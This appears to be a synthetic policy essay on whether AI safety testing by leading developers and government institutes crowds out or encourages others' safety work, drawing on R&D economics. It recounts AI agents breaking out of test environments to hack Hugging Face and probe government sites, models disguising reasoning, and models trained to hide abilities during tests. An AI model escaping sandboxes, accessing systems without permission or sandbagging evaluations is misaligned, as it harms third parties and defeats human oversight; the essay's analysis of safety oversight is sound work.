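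Customers may trust a developer more if it publishes many tests, but a model that fails one in public can embarrass the company. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An institute's tests would influence such a company mainly through their effect on customers and regulators. The company would keep its own biology tests if customers asked to see them, and might drop them if a line in the system card about government testing satisfied customers just as well.

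## Does safety work by a leading AI company displace work by others?

Leading AI developers can also be dominant providers of safety work. A growing share of AI safety research takes place inside them, and rivals, universities and charities might do less as a result. But the best-developed argument for displacement is that charities and universities often pay for safety work that a company would otherwise have paid for itself.

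### Work a company would have funded anyway

Some safety work pays for itself, so a profit-maximising developer keeps funding safety projects as long as each one earns more than the same money would if spent on making models more capable.

Suppose five safety projects cost £1 million each and would bring the company £3 million, £2 million, £1.4 million, £0.9 million and £0.5 million, while £1 million spent on capabilities would bring it £1.2 million. The company funds the first three projects. If a charity pays for the project worth £1.4 million to the company, the same three go ahead and the company has £1 million more to spend on capabilities. If the charity instead pays for the one worth £0.9 million, four go ahead. The charity adds more safety work by picking the project that is worth less to the company.

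*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) made an early version of this argument about alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developer intends). Much alignment work also makes models more useful, so government funding for it might replace developers' own spending. The paper therefore advises governments and foundations to choose work that reduces risk a lot compared with how much it improves the product.

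The argument assumes that the company would have done the project just as well and just as soon. It also does not account for publication. The company might have kept the results to itself, whereas a university would probably publish them for every other developer to use. The charity's money would then have done some good even though it replaced the company's.

### Preventing the accidents that frighten people

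Safety work can also displace other safety work by preventing accidents. A visible accident worries managers, voters and ministers, and they respond with more safety work. If that work reduces accidents, people worry less and spending falls again.

How much an outsider can achieve then depends on how companies respond. Suppose there would be 100 visible accidents a year with no safety work, and each unit of work prevents one. If companies do one unit for every accident that still happens, they do 50 units and there are 50 accidents. When a charity adds 20 units, the companies cut back to 40, and accidents fall to 40 instead of 30. If the companies instead accept 50 accidents a year, they cut back to 30 units, there are still 50 accidents, and the charity's work only saves them money.

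Neither version applies to work that has no effect on today's accidents, such as research on how countries could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Both versions also depend on people noticing warnings and acting on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

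Allowing small accidents because they get safety work funded seems reckless, since accidents can have victims and nobody can be sure that the next one will be small. Developers can also produce warnings without harming anyone, by publishing alarming test results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations of recent incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems.

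### From a leading company to everyone else

Safety work by a leading company can lower a rival's safety spending, leave it unchanged or raise it. Suppose a rival has the same five projects to choose from. If the leader publishes a method that does the job of the £1.4 million project, the rival can adopt it and save most of the cost. If the leader builds a system for monitoring its own users, the rival still has to build one. And if customers start asking why the rival's model is less safe than the leader's, the project worth £0.9 million to the rival might become worth £1.3 million, and the rival would fund it.

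A non-profit or a university has no product to spend the savings on. If it finds that a leading company is already studying its topic, it will probably switch to another safety topic and invest as much in safety as before. A foundation can more easily move its money to other causes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many funders of AI safety have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that also pays for malaria nets. If such a funder decided that companies were doing enough safety work, it could spend its money on nets instead.

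A leading company's safety work might also make others complacent. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work could create a false sense of security about one AI system, or about AI systems in general, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. An overrated testing institute poses a similar problem, but a leading company may never have claimed to protect anyone else.

### What rivals gain

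The case against displacement is that a leader's work makes safety cheaper for its rivals and harder for them to avoid. There is good evidence that rivals copy safety methods that also improve their products. For example, researchers intended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots commercially successful, so companies had a strong reason to use it.

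Adoption is harder to prove for methods that mainly reduce risk. OpenAI warned that models can learn to disguise the reasoning they write out before answering, and researchers from several organisations later issued a joint warning. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on this written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and changed its systems to make this less likely. The warnings may have influenced Anthropic, but it doesn't say where its concern came from.

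In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which made it harder for other developers to argue that competition makes such tests impossible. A rival is likely to be a demanding tester, because it brings different methods and gains little by being lenient. But we can't tell from the exercise whether either company did less of its own testing because of the other's. Two companies of similar standing are probably less tempted to rely on each other's testing than a small company is to rely on theirs.

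Companies also compete for customers and for engineers who care about safety, which rewards them for matching the leader's safety work. But they can also follow a leader that does less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to outside reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. They may have copied one another, or each may have separately decided that its commitment was too expensive.

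Cheaper safety can even make the public worse off. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a model becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by releasing a model, but in an accident the rival would lose 100 and other people would lose 300. If the chance of an accident is 15%, the rival expects to lose 5 overall and doesn't release the model. If a method borrowed from the leader cuts the chance to 5%, the rival expects to gain 5 and releases it, but the expected loss to other people is 15. The release has a positive expected benefit for the rival and other people combined only if the chance is below 2.5%. A leader that shares a partial fix could therefore do harm unless somebody can stop the rival from releasing the model too early.

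### Research that stays inside

Rivals get none of these benefits if the leader keeps its research secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on published accounts and conversations with current and former employees. It states with confidence that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves, but its explanations for why they do so are much more tentative.

Accounts of how much safety work is published differ even within OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, in reflections on the company published in July 2025, said most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said most of its research relevant to extinction risk was published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a much wider range of work, including defences against hate speech and abuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that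 drew attention to extinction risk. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish, though they had to weigh the benefit against the time it took.

Developers often have innocent reasons for not publishing their safety methods. Writing a paper takes weeks, and publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help criminals. But a developer might also hold back a method because customers will pay more for the only safe model on the market, or because the method is expensive and critics would ask why the developer wasn't using it. Interviewees in a 2025 study of self-driving cars similarly saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their own companies.

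Secrecy makes free riding harder, so it can increase what others spend. Suppose three developers need the same safety method, which costs £10 million to invent or £2 million to adapt from a published description. If each invents it in secret, they spend £30 million. If one publishes it and the others adapt it, they spend £14 million and are just as safe. Publishing crowds out £16 million of spending, which the companies could use for other safety work. However, *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that making each company build its own team could have one advantage, because the team will understand the method better and may apply it better.

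Secrecy is worse for outside researchers, who have to guess what the companies are doing. They may spend a year on a problem a company has already solved, or avoid an obvious problem because they assume a company must be working on it. If no company is, the leading developers have crowded out work on that problem without doing any themselves. People then think the leading developers are more reliable than they are, because nobody outside can check.

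Sharing through an industry body could help. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement drafted by the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The publicly known terms do not seem to cover sharing solutions. Even if they did, universities would gain little unless the companies also shared the solutions with them.

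### Where the staff and computers are

Academic researchers also lack the equipment to repeat much of the companies' work. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. The average doctoral student in computer science received about a fifth of what OpenAI's median technical employee earned. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics, but the belief that companies offer better access may be enough to draw researchers away from universities.

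Interest in AI safety research and funding for it have grown outside companies, even as the companies' advantage in computing has grown. Academic supervisors have plenty of interested students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A university that loses its best researchers to a developer may still be able to replace them, although the new staff will need time to learn the work.

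A safety researcher's move from a university to a company also doesn't reduce the number of people working on safety, but it changes who decides what that researcher studies and publishes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Leading companies can also influence which topics outsiders study. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model produces its answers by examining its internals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in this field is misguided and attributes the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. If he is right about the cause, Anthropic has increased others' work on interpretability and possibly reduced their work on other topics. But researchers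 might also have chosen interpretability because it seemed promising, and academic supervisors who adopted it had students and funders asking for it.

### Who dealt with the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a smaller company, was attacked in July 2026 when the safeguards of OpenAI, a leading developer, failed. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

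If Hugging Face had left detection to the developers of the most capable models, it would have waited at least three more days. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work (Straight Arrow News, *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*). It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for security work (OpenAI, 2026), but this access would have been more useful a week earlier.

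OpenAI led the investigation of its own network and hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them. They still produced a 91-page report, compared with 37 pages from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

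The outside investigators seem to have added to OpenAI's work without replacing it. OpenAI drew on their findings, and they took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered much less than "independent investigation" might suggest. Greenblatt (2026), the team's member from Redwood, explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's plans for repairs. Nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own account runs from May to 19 July. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and so couldn't confirm it.

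Anyone who missed these limits might see no need for another inquiry, a conclusion METR tried to prevent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for independent researchers to find the causes of such behaviour and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

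OpenAI's review of its agents evidently did not stop another outsider, the research lab Transluce, from conducting its own. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) says that Transluce reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack another American government website.

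### What companies did afterwards

OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. It attributes these changes partly to the attack and partly to the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. Since OpenAI caused the attack, its response provides little evidence about how one company's safety work affects another's.

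Anthropic's response is more informative, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presented the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as one of the changes Anthropic was making after the summer's incidents. The transfer was part of an effort Anthropic began in early April because its models were becoming attractive to attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing fast. Most of the teams had finished by early summer. The engineers worked on reliability and privacy as well as security.

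The table separates what Anthropic did before the July attack from what it did afterwards, with the reasons Anthropic gave.

| Action | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From early April | More capable models and wider use of agents |
| Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | April | Flawed tasks were outpacing its checks |
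| Looked for similar incidents in its own testing | July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models | After its own incidents | Its own incidents |
| Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | After its own incidents | Its own incidents |
| Strengthened the isolation of its test environments | By the end of August | Its own incidents and OpenAI's disclosure |

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its investigation had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found these incidents later or never. Anthropic paused tests and training because of its own incidents, but OpenAI's disclosure probably led it to do so sooner. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to build some of its simulations. This is fairly direct evidence that one developer's incident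 reporting can lead another to do more safety work, though Anthropic does not say how much the work cost.

OpenAI had monitored much of its training and internal coding, but not the tests in which the attack began. Anthropic's security effort had largely missed evaluations too, especially those run by outside organisations. Its three incidents happened because a test environment run by one of these organisations was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had relied mainly on the environment being set up correctly, and usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic may have taken less care because it expected the outside evaluator to be careful. But it also checked only samples of its own tests, so it might have been just as careless without an outside evaluator.

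Some companies responded by building defences that don't depend on the leading developers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, formed an alliance with 36 other technology companies to share AI models, data and security tools. Microsoft and SpaceX joined, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. Nvidia cited the Hugging Face attack and said companies needed to "avoid single points of failure". As with the CVE programme, others invested in alternatives once they had reason to doubt a provider. But Nvidia sells more chips when companies run their own models, and members may be sharing tools they already had.

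The attack made AI agents look more dangerous and the leading developers look less reliable. Either change would give other companies a reason to spend more on safety, so their response can't show how much they had relied on OpenAI before the attack.

### Do weaker companies rely on stronger ones?

The most recent independent safety ratings show large differences between developers. In summer 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

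A low score can mean that a company discloses little, so the scores don't show that three careful companies are doing the safety work for the others. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the method didn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and change. The scores cover governance and openness as well as testing, and they don't measure spending or staff.

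A company that really does little safety work may have reasons unrelated to the leaders, such as having less money, less dangerous models, or managers who think the risks are exaggerated. Showing that it is free riding would require evidence that it would do more if Anthropic and OpenAI did less. Changes in rank over time don't settle this either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though both could use the same published research.

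Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of its own tests and works with a variety of outside testers. That counts against the simple view that outside testing replaces a company's own, but a company that takes risk seriously would probably do more of both anyway.

The ratings themselves may encourage companies to do more safety work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to make safety practices comparable so that companies face pressure to improve. This pressure works better on a company that sells to cautious customers than on one whose customers mainly want a cheap model. It may also push companies towards work that earns a better grade, such as publishing a policy they already had.

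A better test of free riding would be to track what low-scoring companies do after a leader publishes a useful safety method. If a company adopts the method and closes its own project, it is relying on the leader. A company that had no such project and ignores the method is neglecting safety, but it isn't free riding.

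## How can a provider be set up so that others keep investing?

A testing institute can influence how others respond to it by deciding how much to promise, whether to give its tools away, and whether to build every test itself or pay others to build some. Governments have made similar choices about scientific research for decades, and their spending often leads companies to spend more.

### When public research brings in private money

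*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests whether government funding for research and development (R&D) displaces companies' own. It uses data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Because promising ideas can attract both public and private money, the paper uses changes in defence budgets as an instrument. These changes tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When a country spends more on defence research, aerospace gets far more of the increase than textiles, whether or not aerospace companies have good ideas that year.

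Moretti and colleagues estimate that 10% more government-funded R&D leads to 5% to 6% more privately funded R&D. In an earlier version of the paper, their estimate was 4.3%. Companies also employed more research staff while wages rose only a little, so the extra money did not just raise researchers' pay.

How much money a 5% or 6% increase adds depends on how much companies were already spending. Suppose a government spends £100 million on an industry's research and companies spend £300 million. Another £10 million from the government then brings in £15 million to £18 million from companies. If the companies were spending only £20 million, it brings in about £1 million. Some kinds of AI safety work may be closer to the second case, because few companies pay for them. The French data also measure how firms respond to public money they receive themselves, so they are better evidence about grants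 than about an institute's own tests.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research, is a closer match to a dominant provider. It scores grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Some research areas therefore get more money than others by luck, because more of their applications fall just above the cut-off than just below it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses these chance differences to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led drug and biotechnology companies to obtain 2.7 more patents, or about one patent for every two or three grants.

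That figure accounts for crowding out because it also includes company patents on related subjects that did not build on NIH work. If public research had led companies to drop their own projects, the total would have been lower. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. But more patents do not necessarily mean more spending, since a company could obtain them for less money if public research had done the difficult part.

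### Why it sometimes works the other way

Public research can encourage private research by giving companies new ideas, training people whom they then hire, or paying for a laboratory that makes further projects worth doing. A government that buys the results also creates a market for them. But public research can discourage private research if it competes for the same few specialists, or if it helps new rivals enter the market and so lowers what a company can earn from its inventions.

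*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) separates some of these effects for American listed companies between 1980 and 2015. The table shows what happened when the supply of relevant university patents or doctoral dissertations rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data.

| Increase in | Company patents | Company scientific papers | Leading scientists employed |
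|---|---|---|---|
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Doctoral dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |

University inventions replaced companies' own, while newly trained scientists led companies to do more research. Published papers had little effect on average. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, found that papers encouraged company research more in the life sciences and at firms close to the technological frontier. Evidence from medical research may therefore overstate this encouragement in other fields, as Arora and colleagues warn, though leading AI developers are close to the frontier.

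If the pattern carries over to AI, an institute that gives developers a finished test will tend to replace their work, while one that trains testers will tend to add to it. An institute that hires experienced testers from a small evaluator neither replaces developers' work nor adds to it, at least until somebody trains new testers to fill the vacancies.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on the recipient's size. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, compared Czech firms that narrowly won or missed a research subsidy. At small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional R&D spending. At large firms, the subsidies crowded out private spending. Smaller firms had more trouble raising money elsewhere, so they had projects waiting for funding, whereas large firms could already pay for the projects they wanted.

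Reviews of this literature are less encouraging than its best-known studies. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combined 52 studies and rejected crowding out, but found no evidence of much additional private spending. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that 40% to 45% of the estimates in earlier reviews showed crowding out or no additional private R&D. An institute's own testing is more like research that governments carry out themselves than like subsidized R&D. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D*, another survey, found that publicly performed R&D generally stimulates private R&D.

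All these studies concern research that companies hope to profit from. A drug company that reads a useful NIH paper can turn it into a product, but a developer that reads about a new danger in its models may see only a new expense. Public safety work therefore probably has to be designed more deliberately than public medical research to attract private investment.

### Refuse to call any model safe

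The British institute has declined to certify models from the start. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and that its work was a secondary check. On its first anniversary, it repeated that its tests were not government safety certificates and that companies were "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models.

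A certificate would give a company two reasons to test less. The company might think its model had no flaws left, and it might also expect to lose less if a flaw turned up. Suppose an undetected flaw would cost a company £50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and there is a 5% chance that one remains after the institute's tests. For £1 million, the company can run its own tests, which halve this chance. They save it £1.25 million on average, so it runs them. Now suppose a certificate would spare the company half of the £50 million, because courts and customers would partly blame the government. The same tests then save only £625,000, so the company drops them, even though neither the institute's reliability nor the company's opinion of it has changed.

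A provider that refuses to certify AI models leaves a problem for buyers such as hospitals, which lack the expertise to test a model and want somebody trustworthy to say whether it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, argued that Britain's AI Safety Institute was failing to provide appropriate assurance. It called for legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangements, and for AI systems to be tested where people use them, jointly with the regulators of those sectors.

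Most of this is possible without certifying models. A law can let a regulator test a model without letting it approve the model. A health regulator could tell the hospital which uses had been tested and what went wrong, but the hospital would still have to decide for itself whether to use the model. If it couldn't, the regulator might have to approve the hospital's specific use, which would be a narrower promise than calling the whole model safe.

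A disclaimer on a website may also have little effect. The 2024 document said the institute could not evaluate every released model and chose which to test by estimating risk from factors such as the computing power used in training. A small company is more likely to have heard the minister's broader promise to Parliament a year later. Developers also have an incentive to mention a government test in a system card, but little reason to mention the disclaimer. The institute could share its results only with developers who agree to print its list of what it did not test beside any mention of what it did.

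Nobody seems to have measured whether disclaimers like these change how much companies test. The AI Security Institute believes that independent evaluations help by "incentivising best efforts at improving safety", even though they can't establish that a system is safe. That is plausible if an institute's findings would embarrass a developer, but an institute isn't neutral about its own influence.

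### Give away tools and share the cost of research

Free tools encourage private testing by lowering its fixed costs. Suppose a small evaluator wants to sell a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Writing the software costs £300,000, running the test costs £40,000 per client, and each client pays £80,000. The evaluator needs eight clients to break even, and there may not be eight companies with models worth testing. If free tools cut the software cost to £60,000, the evaluator needs only two clients.

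Inspect, the British institute's testing software, works in this way. According to the AI Safety Institute, other governments and some leading developers were using it by late 2024, when the institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests. A shared tool can also spread mistakes. If Inspect recorded a model's refusals wrongly, every organisation using it could make the same error and be reassured when their results agreed. The ready-made tests carry more of this risk than the underlying software, since two teams can write quite different tests on the same software. An institute could reasonably give the software to everyone and pay some outside teams to write tests without seeing the institute's own.

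Grants are a more direct way to bring in money. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with over £15 million in July 2025. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the institute had raised another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of that total to OpenAI and also lists support from Microsoft and others. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and researchers could receive up to £1 million each.

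A developer that contributes money may not be increasing its total spending on safety. OpenAI might otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on alignment inside the company, and Schmidt Sciences might have funded some of the same researchers without the institute. Finding out would require comparing each backer's total spending on alignment before and after it joined. Even if OpenAI's total did not change, the money would have moved from its own staff to outside researchers, who are more likely to publish what they find.

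Some critics might object to a public body taking money from companies it tests. OpenAI could hardly buy a lenient test for £5.6 million, a small sum by its standards, but it might steer the research towards questions that suit it. Giving backers no say in choosing projects would address most of that worry.

Money for outside testers is harder to find. In September 2025 the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and reduce the risks of highly capable AI systems. Applications were due to open in spring 2026, and in July the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund at £11 million. Even if all of it were paid out in one year, the fund would equal only a sixth of the institute's annual budget.

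The Czech results suggest that such a fund should favour small evaluators over large developers. The matching condition that Andreoni and Payne suggested for charities could work here. The government could pay half of a £1 million grant immediately and the other half once the evaluator had raised £500,000 elsewhere. An excellent new evaluator with no contacts might fail to raise the money, so the fund could ask for less from first-time applicants. The fund should probably not count money from a developer whose models the evaluator tests, because the condition would then make the evaluator more dependent on that developer.

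### Leave some tests for others to build

An institute that builds every test itself gives others little chance to learn how. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get a test built: a government institute builds it alone, the institute builds it with hired experts, an outside organisation builds it for pay, or the developer builds it. Building inside an institute protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the developer, but it is expensive and does nothing to encourage other test builders.

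They recommend asking who can build a given test before asking who should. Ability depends on expertise, money, security clearances and access to models. The choice among those who can build it then depends on who would be quick and whose interests are close enough to the public's. The table gives their three worked examples.

| What the test measures | What building it requires | Who should build it |
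|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Classified information and deep access to the model | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people misuse biology with unclassified information | Expertise in biology, little access to the model | Outside organisations with public grants, and perhaps developers |
| Whether outsiders can misuse a model for cyberattacks | Some expertise in cybersecurity, little access to the model | Outside organisations with public grants, and perhaps developers |

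Thurnherr and colleagues think that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, so less of it has to be left to institutes than one might expect. A test could measure, for example, how well a model helps someone fix a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The mid-sized company with a model that is good at biology could build such a test with its five specialists. An institute that wanted the company to keep those specialists could say in advance that it would not build the test itself.

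They also worry that an institute could lose its budget. Public spending is under pressure in some countries, and an institute that does all the work could become a "single point of failure". If there were several independent test builders with different sources of money, the others would keep going when one lost its funding. The American centre's troubles since 2025 make this concern more than theoretical.

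An institute has less control over tests it outsources. The outside organisation might build a bad one, and the institute might not notice if it had no part in building it. The memo proposes outsourcing tests whose quality a public body can check, for instance because the builder documents its methods or other researchers have repeated its work. Even then, whoever runs a test and interprets the result may need to know a lot about how it was built. So an institute that outsources tests still needs staff who could have built them.

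Division of labour can also go too far, leaving each danger with only one tester. Suppose an institute can pay for either one team that catches 80% of dangerous flaws or two cheaper teams that each catch 70%. Together, the two teams catch 91% if their misses are unrelated, but only 70% if they miss exactly the same flaws, which is worse than the single team.

### Require or pay for private checks

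Private evaluators need customers as well as grants, and governments can create demand for their work, as they do in defence. Moretti and colleagues cite evidence that American companies do more R&D when they win more military contracts. A law requiring companies to buy tests would create similar demand, which an institute's free tests do not.

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the riskiest models to run their own evaluations. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that neglected the audits it promised would not be breaking the law. Embedded assessments like METR's also depend on the company's consent.

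A legal duty to test prevents the most direct form of crowding out, in which a company drops a test because an institute runs a similar one, though the company can still run the test badly. A duty on only one company in a supply chain can lead another to do less, as Laufer and colleagues found with weak minimum standards. The law should therefore cover both the developer of a model and the company that adapts it.

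A developer may also hire whichever evaluator has the easiest test. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could negotiate evaluators' access to models, so that evaluators depend less on keeping developers happy, and check whether the contracts cover the right dangers. They also think a government might take on evaluators' legal liability for a few years, because a small firm that fears lawsuits may stay out of the market or accept a bad contract. This protection should probably exclude gross negligence, since an evaluator that could never be sued might become careless.

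Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further with what they call regulatory markets. A government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise the regulators instead of the companies.

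How the government pays these regulators strongly affects their incentive to improve. Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled such a market and warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Suppose one regulator watches ten developers and earns £1 million for each one it catches. If it becomes so good that all ten behave safely, it earns nothing, so it has little reason to get that good. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators by default, unless they miss something they should have found. At £200,000 per developer, a regulator that kept all ten safe would earn £2 million a year, and would lose money only if it missed something it should have caught.

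But somebody has to discover the misses. A government institute could do so by retesting a random sample of the models that private regulators had passed, which private evaluators can't easily do for themselves. Developers could not count on the institute to replace their own checks, because they would not know which models it would retest.

A requirement to buy tests may also come too early. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report that found that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. If the law forced companies to buy such tools, it would create a market for bad tests. The government considered certifying evaluators' methods but decided the market was not mature enough. It thought certificates might suggest a consensus that does not exist, and that they would be hard to update. It also pointed to a scheme for cybersecurity products in which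 certification took six months to a year on average. That is longer than the five months between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and its much stronger successor.

For now, the government plans to work towards making AI assurance a recognised profession, starting with a code of ethics and a list of the skills testers need. Governments could meanwhile require disclosure, which does not depend on settled standards. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest making developers report the evaluations they build and run, and perhaps register their internal safety evaluations beforehand. An institute could then see which dangers nobody planned to test for. Registration would also make it harder for a company to quietly drop a test after hearing that the institute had its own.

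Liability and insurance could create demand for safety tests without a list of required ones. Suppose a developer must pay £200 million if its model causes a certain kind of accident, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. An insurer would then pay an average of £4 million a year. If an independent test costing £500,000 would halve the chance of an accident, the insurer could take up to £2 million off the premium of any developer that buys it, and most developers would.

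Insurance does not eliminate crowding out, however. If a free institute test has already cut the chance of an accident to 0.4%, halving it again saves the insurer only £400,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy the £500,000 test. Insurance does make the insurer's opinion of the institute matter, rather than the manager's. A manager may overrate the institute because it is convenient, but an insurer that overrates it loses money. This works for accidents frequent enough for insurers to learn from, but it works badly for catastrophes. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying £1 billion has no reason to insure against a £100 billion loss, and no insurer has a record of such losses to learn from.

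### Publish what the tests miss

An institute can also help others judge accurately what share of dangers it catches. In the earlier example with three companies, if the institute catches 80% of dangers but the companies believe it catches 90%, the remaining risk rises from 7% to 20%.

Nobody knows how many real flaws an institute has missed, but researchers can plant flaws and count how many it catches. Thurnherr and colleagues note that people have trained models to hide particular abilities during tests. Somebody could mix 40 such models with ordinary ones and have the institute test them all. If it catches 28, its success rate is 70%, with a margin of error from about 55% to 82%. Even with that wide range, a company that believed the rate was 95% would have reason to lower its estimate. The success rate for real flaws may well be lower than the measured rate, because planted flaws are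 likely to resemble flaws people already know about.

Separate detection rates for each danger would be more useful than an overall rate because a company could use them to decide where to add testing. Suppose an institute catches 90% of biological dangers, 70% of cyber dangers and 20% of cases in which a model deceives its users. A company can afford one extra team, which would catch half of what the institute misses in one field. The team would cut the share of dangers that get through from 10% to 5% in biology, or from 80% to 40% in deception. The company couldn't see this difference from an overall rate of 60%.

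If the institute publishes a good rate, companies that had underrated it may cut their own testing. Withholding the rate would avoid this, but companies then couldn't tell the institute from a worse one that also withheld its rate. Publishing the rates by field makes the cuts less harmful, because companies will mostly cut testing in the fields where the institute is strong.

The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it kept its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it would publish only some of its results. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them harmlessly even though the model was still dangerous. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could also help criminals do the same.

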